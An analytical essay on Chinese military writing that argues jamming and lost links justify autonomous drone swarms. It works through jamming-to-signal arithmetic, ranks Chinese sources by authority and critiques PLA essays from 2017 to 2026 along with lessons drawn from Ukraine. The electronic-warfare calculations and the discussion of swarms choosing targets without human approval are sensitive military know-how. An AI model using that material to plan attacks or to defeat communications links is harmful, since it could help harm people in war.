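# Jamming and lost links as an argument for autonomous drone swarms in Chinese military writing

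## How a drone swarm depends on radio, and which Chinese texts count as evidence

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate to carry out a shared task. Authors in and around the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, argue that in a serious war, jamming, false signals and crowded radio spectrum will cut a swarm's link to its human operators, so the swarm must be able to finish its mission without them. If they are right, commanders who want to control an attack must make most of their decisions before launch, because nobody may be able to recall the drones afterwards.

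The argument that jamming and lost links make autonomous swarms necessary rests partly on a claim about radio that anyone can check with school algebra. It is harder to establish whether the PLA as an institution believes the argument, because Chinese writing on swarms ranges from state policy documents down to patents.

### Four things an enemy can attack

A drone swarm relies on two communication links, satellite navigation and onboard sensors. The operator link is the radio or satellite connection that carries commands from a human to the swarm and data back. The inter-drone link lets the drones share data and coordinate, including which drone takes which target, what each has detected and how far apart to fly. Satellite navigation, such as GPS or China's BeiDou, gives every drone its position and a common clock. Onboard sensors include cameras, radar and the inertial units that measure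 acceleration and turning, and most of them need no outside transmitter.

Jamming drowns out a wanted signal with radio energy. Spoofing sends a false signal, usually for satellite navigation, that the receiver accepts as real. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese engineering review, distinguishes the two by what each damages. Jamming lowers the signal-to-noise ratio and increases the number of bits received wrongly, while spoofing lowers the credibility of the signal. Encryption and authentication let a drone reject forged orders, but they don't help it receive genuine orders blocked by jamming.

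The operator link consists of two links, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back, and a jammer can break one without the other. Jamming works on the receiver, so an enemy must overpower the radio on the drone to stop commands. To stop the video, as the textbook *EW 102* points out, the enemy must jam the receiver at the ground station. A jammer close to the swarm and far from the operator may therefore leave the operator able to watch an attack but not direct it. Spoofing the operator link means forging commands, which is difficult if the link has sound encryption.

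*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) describes how jamming a single link between drones can lead to loss of communication across the whole network, causing disorganised flight or collisions. How far the damage spreads depends on the network's layout, since a drone that can reach six neighbours has other routes for its messages if one link fails, while a drone at the end of a chain has none. Forged messages are a different danger, because a drone that accepts a false position from a supposed neighbour may steer around an aircraft that is not there.

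When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone has to estimate its position from its other instruments, and the error grows over time. Spoofing can be worse, because the drone navigates to the wrong place without detecting the error. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers degraded positioning this way, and lists control, telemetry (the status data a drone sends back) and satellite navigation as separate targets for a jammer. Radio noise can also blind a radar, but it doesn't affect a camera's view. Cameras are vulnerable to smoke, weather and decoys instead, so Zhao and colleagues treat planted false targets as a perception problem with its own countermeasures.

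A swarm can lose one of the four links without losing the others, because the links may use different frequencies, end at different receivers and cover very different distances. Some designs, however, make one link depend on another. *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) studies a swarm that reaches its ground station through one relay drone, so every drone loses the operator when the relay does. A small drone that responds to a lost operator link by flying home usually needs satellite navigation to get there. Links can also fail without enemy jamming. Small multirotors commonly use the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands, which they share with household Wi-Fi, and Zhao and colleagues name Wi-Fi as a main source of interference for the smallest drones.

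### Why the operator link tends to fail first

A radio signal weakens as it spreads. In free space, meaning a clear path with nothing to reflect or block the waves, the power covers a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter as much. The US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) gives the one-way loss as (4πR/λ)², where R is the distance and λ the wavelength. The jamming and the wanted signal both suffer this loss on their way to the same receiver. Dividing one received power by the other cancels the wavelength and the receiver's own antenna, and leaves the jamming-to-signal ratio:

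J/S = (Pj Gj / Ps Gs) × (Ds / Dj)²

- J and S are the powers of the jamming and of the wanted signal as they arrive at the receiver.
- Pj and Ps are the powers that the jammer and the wanted transmitter send out.
- Gj and Gs are the gains of their antennas towards the receiver. Gain is the factor by which an antenna concentrates power in one direction, compared with one that radiates equally in all directions.
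- Dj is the distance from the jammer to the receiver, and Ds the distance from the wanted transmitter to the receiver.

Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), which are ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, 10 is 10 dB and 1,000 is 30 dB. The formula applies when the jammer puts all its power into the channel in use and the receiving antenna is equally sensitive in both directions.

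Suppose a 100-watt jammer is 5 km from a drone, and every antenna has the same gain. The operator sends commands at 10 watts from 50 km away. The jammer has ten times the operator's power and is a tenth as far away, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the drone is 10 × 10² = 1,000, or 30 dB. A second drone, 0.5 km from the first, transmits at 1 watt. The jammer has a hundred times the second drone's power but is ten times as far away, so J/S for that signal is 100 × 0.1² = 1, or 0 dB.

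The neighbour's signal reaches the drone a thousand times stronger than the operator's, despite having a tenth of the transmitting power, because the neighbour is a hundred times closer. To match the jammer's signal at the drone, the operator would need a 10-kilowatt transmitter or would have to move to within about 1.6 km of the drone, much closer than the jammer is. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, calls the range at which the two signals are equally strong the "parity distance". Inside that distance, the wanted signal can "burn through" the jamming. Warrington argues that planners of jamming pay too much attention to the jammer's strength and too little to the distance between the two radios whose link they want to break.

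The numbers are invented, but the geometry is typical of an attack. A swarm flies away from its operator and towards the defender's jammers, so Ds grows and Dj shrinks, while the spacing between the drones can stay the same. The link between drones is still not safe, because a ratio of 0 dB means the jamming is as strong as the signal, and many ordinary digital radios would already be failing. The ratio rises to 4 (6 dB) if the drones spread out to 1 km and falls to 0.04 (−14 dB) if they close up to 100 m.

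Satellite navigation is easier to jam than either link. A GPS satellite radiates the equivalent of roughly 500 watts from some 20,000 km away, so J/S for the same jammer is about 3 million, or 65 dB. The coding of the civilian GPS signal recovers around 40 dB of this, but the remaining 25 dB is still more than enough for the jammer to block reception. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, satellite links in general are easier to jam or imitate because the long path weakens their signals.

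Changing the assumptions moves the figures a good deal.

| Change to the example | Operator link, J/S | Inter-drone link, J/S |
|---|---|---|
| None (free space) | 30 dB | 0 dB |
| Power falls with the fourth power of distance on every path | 50 dB | −20 dB |
| Spread spectrum or a directional antenna gives each link 20 dB | 10 dB | −20 dB |
| The jammer is 0.5 km from the drone instead of 5 km | 50 dB | 20 dB |

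The fourth-power row applies to radios near the ground, where the direct wave and its reflection partly cancel. Warrington works through an example with two radios 3 km apart and a somewhat stronger jammer 4 km from one of them. The jamming arrives 3 dB above the signal, so the radios must move to within 2.5 km of each other for the signal to at least match it. That distance falls to 1.9 km if the jammer is 3 km away and rises to 3.1 km if it is 5 km away, in which case the radios can communicate without moving.

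Rough ground increases the advantage of the side that is closer to the receiver. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a manual for planners of ground-based jamming, rates terrain with a factor that runs from 2 over water or level ground to 5 in rocky mountains or desert. In its worked example, the enemy transmitter has 5 watts and is 9 km from the target receiver. The jammer is 17 km away over moderately rough country (factor 4) and needs about 125 watts, compared with about 35 over level ground. Rough terrain hurts the jammer in this case because it is farther away than the transmitter, but in the swarm example the operator is farther away, so it would hurt the operator instead. Conditions are closer to free space for drones at altitude, though a ridge between jammer and drone may still block the jamming. The operator can also lose line of sight without any jamming. Over smooth ground, a drone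 50 km from an operator with a five-metre mast drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 100 m.

Directional antennas help a link by concentrating the sender's power and by making the receiver least sensitive in the jammer's direction, a technique called null-steering. They also help jammers. In the Army's example, a directional antenna halves the power the jammer needs, to 62.5 watts. The geometry for using directional antennas favours the operator link, since the operator is usually behind the drone and the jammer in front. It is less favourable for links between drones, because a drone's neighbours are on all sides and moving.

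With spread spectrum, the sender spreads a signal over a far wider band than the data require, following a code or a pattern of frequency hops that the receiver knows. The receiver reverses the spreading, which leaves most of the jamming spread across the band. Spreading by a factor of 100 gives an advantage of about 20 dB over the jamming. It also lowers the data rate, so a short command such as "abort" can get through jamming that destroys live video. This matters for the Chinese argument because a human who cannot see through the drone's camera may still be able to stop it. With 20 dB from coding and another 10 dB from the antenna, the operator's signal in the example is as strong as the jamming, but a jammer with ten times the power would put it 10 dB behind again.

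Relays shorten the radio path, but their benefit is limited because the relay must also receive the operator's signal. A 10-watt relay 5 km behind the leading drone cuts the jamming-to-signal ratio at that drone from 30 dB to 10 dB, but at the relay, 45 km from the operator and 10 km from the jammer, the ratio is 23 dB. Raising transmitter power is difficult on a small aircraft with a limited battery, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* notes. The same survey found no standard benchmarks for the anti-jamming performance of small drones, so one maker's claim of a "jam-resistant" link is hard to compare with another's. According to the Hoover Institution essay, optical links are more promising because their narrow beams are difficult to intercept or jam, but optical links between drones in flight are at an early stage of development.

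The physics supports the modest claim that a distant operator with ordinary radios will often lose contact with the drones before they lose contact with each other. This is an argument for link-independent autonomy, the ability of a swarm to continue its mission without an operator link. How far a human should supervise an attack while the link works is a separate question, for which the PLA has its own three categories.

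### Which Chinese texts carry weight

The same sentence about jamming can be very different evidence in a defence white paper than in an officer's essay. The white papers are the most authoritative texts, which the Chinese government publishes as statements of policy. Peter Mattis, in War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), calls them useful propaganda that has to contain some truth. Mattis considers them good sources for basic terms, concepts and policies but poor ones for actual capabilities.

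*The Science of Military Strategy*, a title that two PLA institutions have used, belongs with these texts. As Mattis explains, a team of 35 from the Academy of Military Science wrote the 2013 edition and coordinated it with the PLA departments concerned. The academy answers to the Central Military Commission, which heads China's military command. The 2020 edition comes from the National Defense University, and the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook for senior officers, with new material on "intelligentization". The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean war shaped by artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Both editions show what the PLA is willing to teach, but neither is an order or formal doctrine. They contain little about how much autonomy a swarm should have, and a lower-ranking text cannot establish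 the PLA's position on that question.

*China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, comes next. Its articles carry their authors' names and show which ideas serious theorists are debating. An idea that writers from different institutions repeat there for years probably has some standing, but a single article may have no more standing than its author. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who theorise grandly about information warfare often speak only for themselves, and there is no reason to think those who write about swarms are different.

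Signed essays in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, rank below the journal. Publication means that editors found an idea acceptable and wanted soldiers to read it. The essays are short, seldom give evidence, and often describe a war the author expects, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA has decided or can do, though a good one to which arguments are in circulation.

Technical journals and patents are the weakest evidence of military thinking but the best evidence of whether a swarm can hold together under jamming. Even so, a swarm that works in simulation may fail in flight, and a patent records what an applicant claims to have invented, which may never be built. An engineer who opens a paper with the danger of lost links is explaining why the problem deserves study, and may have no view on how China should fight.

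The review by Zhao and colleagues is sound evidence of what Chinese engineers know about interference, but it is not evidence of PLA doctrine. A reader could easily mistake it for such evidence because it is Chinese, concerns swarms and discusses jamming at length. However, the first policy documents in its reference list are plans for national transport and the digital economy, and the tasks in its tables include surveying and logistics as well as border patrol and strategic surveillance.

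Readers can also misjudge a text by its author's affiliation, because not all the universities and state firms that publish on swarms are part of the PLA. The National University of Defense Technology is, but the arms manufacturers NORINCO and CASIC are state-owned companies outside it. Beihang University does a great deal of aerospace research for defence but answers to a civilian ministry. Authors outside the PLA may work on military contracts and know its requirements well, but they also have products to sell or grants to win, and predicting that future war will require autonomous swarms suits both aims.

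*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, concludes from Chinese writings of 2019 to 2024 that China, after lagging behind the leading military powers in swarm research, intends to speed up. This intention is CNA's inference, and a reasonable one, but it should not be cited as something the PLA has announced.

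## The argument as PLA journals and newspapers state it

Chinese authors who connect lost links with autonomous swarms usually do so in a sentence or two of an essay about something wider. Taken together, those sentences make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable enemy will contest the spectrum with jamming, spoofing and attacks on the network.
2. Operator links will then fail, or orders will arrive too late to be useful.
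3. A swarm that waits for orders will fail when they do not come.
4. The swarm must therefore sense, decide and coordinate by itself.

Most authors assert only one or two of these steps, so the complete argument is one an outside reader has pieced together and should not be taken as a PLA position.

Step 2 covers two different problems, jamming and slow orders. An enemy can jam the link, though a stronger radio or a closer relay may restore it. Orders can come late even over a perfect link, because people need time to look at a picture and decide. Jamming is a reason for a swarm to act alone while the link is down, but slow orders are a reason to do so even while a human is connected and watching.

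Step 4 is ambiguous too. In the weak version, drones that lose contact keep flying, hold formation, avoid one another and continue their existing tasks until contact returns. In the strong version, the swarm completes the mission, including the attack, without any link. "Autonomous operations" can mean either, and an author who uses only that phrase may not have chosen between them.

### Statements of the argument from 2017 to 2021

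Two Taiwanese officers, Chen Chin-ping and Hsu Ming-ching, write in *Mainland China's Drone "Swarm Operations"* that the idea of swarm operations came to China from the United States, where they date it to the late 1990s. They cite Chinese texts from 2017 and 2019 for the view that aircraft must be able to perceive and understand a hostile, fast-changing battlefield for themselves. This is an early form of step 4, but it is based on the uncertainty of the battlefield, which an aircraft can face even when its radio works. In Chen and Hsu's summary, the swarm also receives information from the rest of the force and passes its findings back from drone to drone, which assumes that some links survive.

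Drawing on American research, Li Jiafu argued in *China Military Science* in 2018 that a swarm needs only a small window of usable spectrum. Li also called autonomous swarms the main mode of the future.

The small window is plausible because a drone that interprets its own camera images can send its neighbours the results instead of the video. Live video might take 2 million bits per second. A drone's position, heading and chosen target fit into about 200 bits, so sending them five times a second takes 1,000 bits per second, a two-thousandth of the video's data rate. Fifty drones could share their status at a fortieth of the data rate of one video feed. If a drone spreads its 1,000 bits per second over the spectrum the video would have filled, it gains about 33 dB against a jammer.

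However, the same arithmetic applies to orders from the operator, since a short order needs no more bits than a status message. The 33 dB would cancel the 30 dB advantage that a jammer 5 km away has over a distant operator, but not the 50 dB advantage it has at half a kilometre. Li's claim is therefore a good reason to expect a swarm's drones to keep communicating with each other under jamming, but it gives weaker support to the idea that no human can reach them.

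Zhang Yuantao and colleagues (2019), Chen Yugong (2020) and, in *PLA Daily*, Gao Kai and Jun Tan (2024) also argued for autonomous swarms on the ground that links will fail. Other PLA authors reached the same conclusion without relying on lost links. In *Some Thoughts on Drone Swarm Operations*, for example, Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin (2019) describe a swarm that fights as programmed beforehand, selects its targets, divides the attack among its members and matches munitions to targets. This is the strong version of the conclusion, since the drones carry out the attack themselves. The three belonged to the PLA's Unit 66133 and published in a magazine on dual-use technology, so the article has little authority as a guide to policy.

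Luo and colleagues start instead from saturation attack, which they trace to a Soviet naval commander of the 1980s. The attacker fires many missiles at a carrier group from several directions within a short time, so that the defences cannot deal with them all. This takes many launchers, a large stock of missiles and a command system that can coordinate different weapons, so Luo and colleagues think it was beyond most armed forces. A swarm replaces the expensive missiles with drones at $1,000 to $10,000 each, and much of the command system with coordination among the drones. Autonomy is attractive here because it is cheaper and faster than a large staff.

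They add that the communication load grows only slowly with the number of drones, which holds if each drone exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A swarm of 100 drones has 600 one-way connections if each drone has six neighbours, compared with 9,900 if every drone sends messages to all the others. The design also has no centre, so the random loss of some drones does not stop the rest. However, a swarm that can withstand the loss of drones may not survive the loss of links.

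Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong state the first premise most plainly, in *PLA Daily* (2021). They write that forces defending against drones are developing ways to break up swarms, destroy their networks and cut their links. They also say that Iran used electronic deception to capture an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011. If that account is right, the Iranians sent the drone false signals, and autonomy would not have helped unless the drone could have recognised them as false.

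Yang and Gao expect people to have much less to do as the technology improves, but they also expect manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed platforms work together, to remain the most effective way of fighting for a long time. They treat an enemy's ability to cut links as one fact about a contest between drones and defences, and do not conclude from it that swarms should fight alone.

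Zhang Yan and Wang Le (2021) supply the third premise in *When Drones Have Swarm Intelligence*. In what they call a centralised swarm, a ground command centre directs every drone and the drones do not communicate with each other. They write that the whole swarm loses its ability to fight if an enemy destroys the link to the ground. They propose instead a distributed swarm, which has no central controller and whose drones share information over links between them.

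As evidence, they cite a 2018 attack in which Syrian rebels sent 13 fixed-wing drones against a Russian air base. They classify the drones as a centralised swarm. The Russians used electronic warfare together with gunfire and missiles, capturing six drones and shooting down seven. This is weak support for the premise, because the electronic attack could have worked on satellite navigation instead of the operator link, and a better network would not have protected the seven drones that were shot down.

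Zhang and Wang also mention American simulations from 2016 that count somewhat against the need for autonomy. The US Navy simulated several hundred attacks on its Aegis air-defence system, each with eight drones that people on the ground flew separately. On average, 2.8 of the eight got past the defences, although the drones shared no information. Much of their success came from numbers alone, at least while every operator's link held.

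A distributed swarm can also depend on a single drone. In one arrangement, modelled on a wolf pack, a better-equipped lead drone finds and tracks the target while the others follow its path. If the leader is lost and no other drone can replace it, the followers are in much the same position as a centralised swarm that has lost its command centre. Moving coordination into the air also doesn't settle who approves an attack. A distributed swarm could arrange its own formation and share out the targets, then hold fire until a human approves the attack.

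### Essays since 2023 give speed and numbers as reasons

Hua Ji (2023) included self-repairing communications in the argument. This fits the weak version better, because drones that can restore their own network have less need to finish a mission out of contact.

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the joint operations college of the PLA's National Defense University, warn in *PLA Daily* (2023) that uncrewed platforms in manned-unmanned teams cannot keep up with a rapidly changing battle if they rely completely on people in the crewed platforms beside them. They worry that people will be too slow when one officer has to operate a vehicle or aircraft, follow the battle and correct the plan for several others at the same time. A severed link is not their concern, because the people are close by and teaming, as they use the term, includes direct exchange of data between the platforms.

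Zhao and Lü want software to take over the routine part of this work. Within limits set by the mission, the uncrewed platforms would hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders with some independence. The commander would keep the high-level decisions and confirm critical events. They also warn against too much integration. A distant artillery unit, for example, may need only a drone's pictures, and would fight worse if it also had to fly the drone.

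Zhao Xiangang is also credited on an article in the PLA Navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, that makes a stronger version of the argument. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published a translation in April 2024. In *Dominating the Battlefield*, Zhao and Su (2024) write that intelligent uncrewed systems can find and identify targets, decide and act "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand".

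Zhao and Su give delay as the reason. Important targets appear without warning and stay exposed only briefly, so the chance to attack may be gone by the time a distant headquarters has responded. They mention both transmission time and the response of the platform, but transmission is rarely the larger part of the delay. A radio signal covers 50 km in less than a fifth of a millisecond, and a relay through a satellite in geostationary orbit adds about a quarter of a second. A person needs much longer to study an image and decide whether to attack. Better radios would barely shorten this delay, and it would exist even if the enemy had no jammers.

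Their examples do little to support the argument. One is the January 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani by an American MQ-9 drone, which they call semi-intelligent. A human crew flies the MQ-9 over a radio link, so the attack shows what an operator can do when the link works. They also describe a palm-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee" that they say was displayed at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in November 2017. The description closely matches the drone in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed at that meeting.

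In March 2026, *PLA Daily* carried an essay on how swarms win by quantity. McCauley reports in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* that the case for such swarms rests on replacing a few expensive, high-performance systems with many cheap ones. CNA found similar advantages of uncrewed systems in Chinese expert writing, none of which depends on a broken communications link: fewer casualties, lower cost, easier operator training and an edge for the weaker side.

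Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026) discuss broken links in *Focus on Unmanned Precision-Destruction Operations*, a *PLA Daily* essay of 29 October. They want the remaining drones to fill the gaps, reorganise and continue the attack on their own if the enemy destroys some drones or a link fails. They also want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and to get better at judging the situation, allocating tasks and attacking by themselves.

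Those sentences come close to the strong version, but much of the essay assumes a working network. Wang and Yan call for a "kill web" that connects many sensors and weapons so they can work on the same targets. Their planning system combines information from several domains in real time and moves forces in response, and common data-link standards let any platform join the network from anywhere. A completely isolated swarm could do none of this. The broken link they have in mind may be one of many, in which case the swarm carries on because its messages take another route.

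| Text | Steps it supports | Main reason for autonomy | Version of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2019 | 4 | Saturation attack at low cost | Strong |
| Yang and Gao, 2021 | 1 | Advancing technology | Neither |
| Zhang and Wang, 2021 | 2, 3 and 4 | Loss of the link to the ground | Weak |
| Zhao and Lü, 2023 | 2 and 4 (late orders) | Overworked commanders | Weak |
| Zhao and Su, 2024 | 2 and 4 (late orders) | Targets that soon disappear | Strong |
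| Wang and Yan, 2026 | 2 and 4 | Broken links, lost drones and speed | Close to strong |

The classification in the last column is an interpretation, since none of these authors distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The two clearest cases of the strong version do not rely on jamming. Zhang and Wang do argue from the loss of a link, but they ask mainly for better coordination.

### From flying alone to choosing a target

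If the first three steps are true, a swarm that loses its operator needs some lost-link behaviour, such as returning, waiting, aborting or continuing. Even returning and waiting require the drones to navigate and avoid collisions without help, so lost links are a direct argument for that kind of autonomy. To conclude that the swarm should continue, a commander must also think that a failed mission would be worse than an attack nobody can supervise.

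That judgement depends on the mission. It may be easy when the target is an air-defence site on an empty island and a landing force is already on its way. It is much harder when the swarm is looking for military trucks on a road that civilians also use. The price of the drones also matters. Wang and Yan want drones cheap enough to expend in large numbers, and such drones are hardly worth bringing home. The swarm can still abort, and little is lost if it does, since the drones were never meant to come back.

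A swarm also doesn't need to choose its own targets to finish an attack without a link. A cruise missile can fly to coordinates that a human selected before launch, with no further orders. A swarm could do the same against a bridge or a runway if it can navigate without satellites. The strong version therefore covers both the ability to attack a target that a human has already picked and the quite different ability to pick one in flight.

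A swarm has to choose its target in flight when the target moves. Zhao and Su supply this premise, which the jamming argument lacks, when they point out that older systems, which follow a program or direct commands, can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets. If a swarm flies 50 km at 100 km/h towards a mobile radar, and the radar drives off at 40 km/h as the swarm launches, then half an hour later the radar could be anywhere within 20 km of where it started, an area of more than 1,200 km². A commander who expects to lose the link can specify the kind of target and the area to search, but the swarm has to identify the radar on its own.

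So the full argument for autonomous choice of targets needs at least two more premises:

5. Important targets will move or appear after launch, so a human cannot pick them in advance.
6. The swarm can recognise them well enough for a commander to accept its mistakes.

The fifth premise is true of many military targets, though not of runways, ports or fuel depots. The sixth is harder to defend, especially given the first, because an enemy able to jam a swarm's links can also be expected to put out decoys and hide its vehicles. CNA found that Chinese writers list camouflage among the ways to counter a swarm, so they have reason to expect it from an opponent. Some of the targets Chinese authors want to hit are also hard to define for a machine. Wang and Yan include an enemy's "war potential" alongside command centres and air-defence sites. An algorithm may learn to recognise a radar, but it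 cannot determine from camera images whether a factory contributes enough to a war to justify an attack.

The argument also depends on jamming that is strong enough to cut the operator link but weak enough to leave the inter-drone links usable, because in step 4 the drones coordinate with each other. If the enemy blocks both, the drones may still do damage, as missiles fired in a salvo do, but they can no longer share what they find or reassign the targets of drones that have been shot down. Li's small window makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

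Another difficulty is that the swarm needs outside help. Yang and Gao insist that uncrewed attackers must have support from reconnaissance, navigation and target-identification systems in space, on land and at sea. The swarm can carry maps and pictures of targets loaded before launch, but anything newer has to arrive by radio, and the jamming that cuts off a human's orders may also cut off the target's latest position. Autonomy would still let the swarm act on the information it carries, but that information may be out of date.

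The arguments from speed and numbers avoid several of these problems because they do not depend on what a jammer can reach. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. If that person took ten seconds to approve a target for each drone, approving all of them would take 16 minutes, even over a perfect link. A commander who wants the drones to strike together must approve targets in groups, approve them before launch or let the swarm choose. The first two options keep a human decision, so the size of a swarm does not make it necessary for machines to select targets, but it does make human control harder, even without jamming.

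An analyst who attributes China's interest in autonomous swarms mainly to jamming may therefore overestimate how much secure communications would reduce that interest. If PLA authors became convinced that operator links would survive, those who argue from lost links would have less reason to want autonomy, but Luo and colleagues and Zhao and Su would have almost as much reason as before.

### What the strategy textbooks leave open

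Higher-ranking texts do not resolve the question. The editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* praise unmanned warfare but do not specify the autonomy it would need. Timing may partly explain this for the 2013 edition, which came out before the American tests that Chinese writers on swarms draw on, held in 2016 and later. But the 2020 edition appeared after several of those tests and after Li's article.

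A more general explanation is that the PLA had not reached a decision. CNA found that Chinese military experts were close to consensus on the importance of uncrewed systems but were still debating the weapons and doctrine with which China would fight future wars. A text coordinated among PLA departments, like the 2013 edition, tends to stick to what its readers already agree on. Its silence is not evidence that the PLA has either approved or rejected swarms that attack without a link.

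State planning documents are similarly general. China's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 called for developing "intelligentized weapons and equipment". According to CNA, a Communist Party news outlet explained that this meant a heavy emphasis on uncrewed platforms, drone swarms and the systems that control them. Such a plan can direct money towards swarms without specifying what they may do when they lose contact with their operators.

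In a work on future air warfare, the military author Chai Shan expects uncrewed systems to adapt and coordinate by themselves, directed by artificial intelligence that makes decisions and manages the force. Crewed aircraft would still fly alongside drone formations. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute credited the work with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Chai presents this as the inevitable next form of air warfare, and so does not need jamming to justify autonomy. The prediction leaves open what a swarm should do if its link fails over a target.

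The most explicit promise comes from CETC's engineers, who claimed on Chinese state television in 2026 that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The engineers were describing a product that their company would like the PLA to buy. They have little authority over policy, and they would not decide whether a commander could let the drones attack without a signal.

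## What Chinese authors take from jamming in recent wars

Li Jiafu made the case for autonomous swarms in 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the idea did not come from that war. The war has since become by far the largest test of how jamming affects drones, and Chinese military and industry authors have followed it closely. Most of what they write about electronic warfare there concerns stopping enemy drones or protecting their own, and they only occasionally conclude that swarms must fight autonomously.

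### Chinese articles on electronic warfare in Ukraine

In 2023 *Small Arms*, a NORINCO magazine, published an article by Zheng Haonan, Song Mingguang and Zhong Bolin on Russia's REX-1, an "electromagnetic gun" that one soldier carries and aims like a rifle. According to CNA's summary, the gun suppresses signals from GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and China's own BeiDou, and interferes with 3G and LTE mobile networks. The authors rate it the most successful anti-drone weapon of the war and say it slows Ukraine's attacks with small drones. They are writing about how a soldier stops a drone, so the obvious lesson is to buy jammers. CNA does not report them making the argument, useful to advocates of swarms, that a gun aimed at one drone at a time is a poor defence against fifty.

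Zhang Wentang's article of the same year has more authority, because it appeared in *Defense Science and Technology Industry*, the magazine of the state agency that oversees China's defence industry. (Cheung and McReynolds (2025), in *Autonomous Battlefield*, give the author of what seems to be the same article as Zhang Wenchang.) According to CNA, Zhang says the war exposed four weaknesses:

- Drones on both sides lack jammers and passive countermeasures, which leaves the larger ones open to attack.
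- New models are hard to fit into existing combat systems, especially small and medium drones that use electronic warfare.
- Russian drones fly too low, carry too little and lag behind those of other countries.
- Russia's air defences were not ready for Ukraine's growing drone attacks.

In the first item, Zhang complains that drones don't carry jammers. Zhang does not discuss cut links there, so the item is not an example of the lost-link argument.

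Zhang's recommendations come closer to linking jamming with autonomous swarms. Zhang wants regular drills in drone attack and defence, new ways to train crewed and uncrewed units together, and fuller use of drones in joint operations. Zhang also calls for research on swarm operations and electronic countermeasures, but does not argue that one creates a need for the other. The last recommendation is a study of shortcomings in communications and intelligence processing, and better radios might address the communications problems as well as autonomous swarms would.

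Other authors draw lessons that depend on working links. Yang Jiahui and colleagues (2022), in *Tactical Missile Technology*, point to the satellite images that supplied attack drones with targets. Feng Zhifang and colleagues (2024), of the PLA's Unit 68398, credit NATO-supported information networks for Ukraine's success in using live drone data to make its other weapons more precise. Zhang and Li, two engineers at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, argue in *Air & Space Defense* (2024) that future drones should have stealth and electronic countermeasures. These would protect a remotely piloted drone as much as an autonomous one.

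Chinese authors also often cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, but they draw almost nothing from it about links. Yang and Gao treat it as a duel between Azerbaijan's attack drones and Armenia's mix of drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. CNA describes three more Chinese articles on the war, all from 2022. One, in *PLA Daily*, is about old An-2 transport aircraft that Azerbaijan flew as decoys to make Armenian air defences reveal their positions. Another, in *Tank and Armored Vehicles*, says that Azerbaijan's swarm attacks turned the war around. In the third, researchers at the PLA Navy's Naval Research Institute say the conflict showed the advantages of swarms for asymmetric strikes. In CNA's account, neither of the last two bases its praise of swarms on jammed or broken links.

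A *PLA Daily* article of 25 March 2026 names electronic warfare as a limit on drones in Ukraine and warns against relying too heavily on satellite links to pilot them. It predicts that advances in AI will let uncrewed systems overcome these obstacles and operate in swarms. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, discusses the article in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). ISW thinks the warning may refer to Russia's trouble with long-range drones after it lost access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on 1 February 2026.

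ISW objects that the war in Ukraine has not shown this. Both armies have experimented with swarms, but small piloted drones still dominate the fighting. This is a good objection to anyone who cites the war as proof, but a weaker one to a forecast about the next stage of drone warfare, because the lack of swarms today doesn't rule them out later.

Chinese officers also have reasons to see the war in Ukraine as confirming what they already believed. Wuthnow, in *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine*, observes that many of the war's supposed lessons confirm strategies the PLA had been considering for years. (Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies makes the same point but takes it from Wuthnow, so it is not independent support.) ISW adds that Xi Jinping made intelligentization a priority in 2020, and that an officer who departs from official policy during Xi's purges takes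 a risk. The PLA may also know more than its published articles show. Russia has reportedly given China tactical advice on using electronic warfare against Western precision weapons (Defense One, 2024).

### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

Good figures for drones lost to jamming are rare, partly because a pilot who loses the video feed often cannot tell whether the cause was jamming, a hill or a faulty radio. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets. FPV drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. The estimate covers failures of every kind, so it is only an upper limit on losses from jamming.

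At those rates, an army needs an average of 2.5 to 5 launches to get one drone to its target, which is sustainable if it has enough drones. Ukraine's forces went from using about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian study based on 38 interviews.

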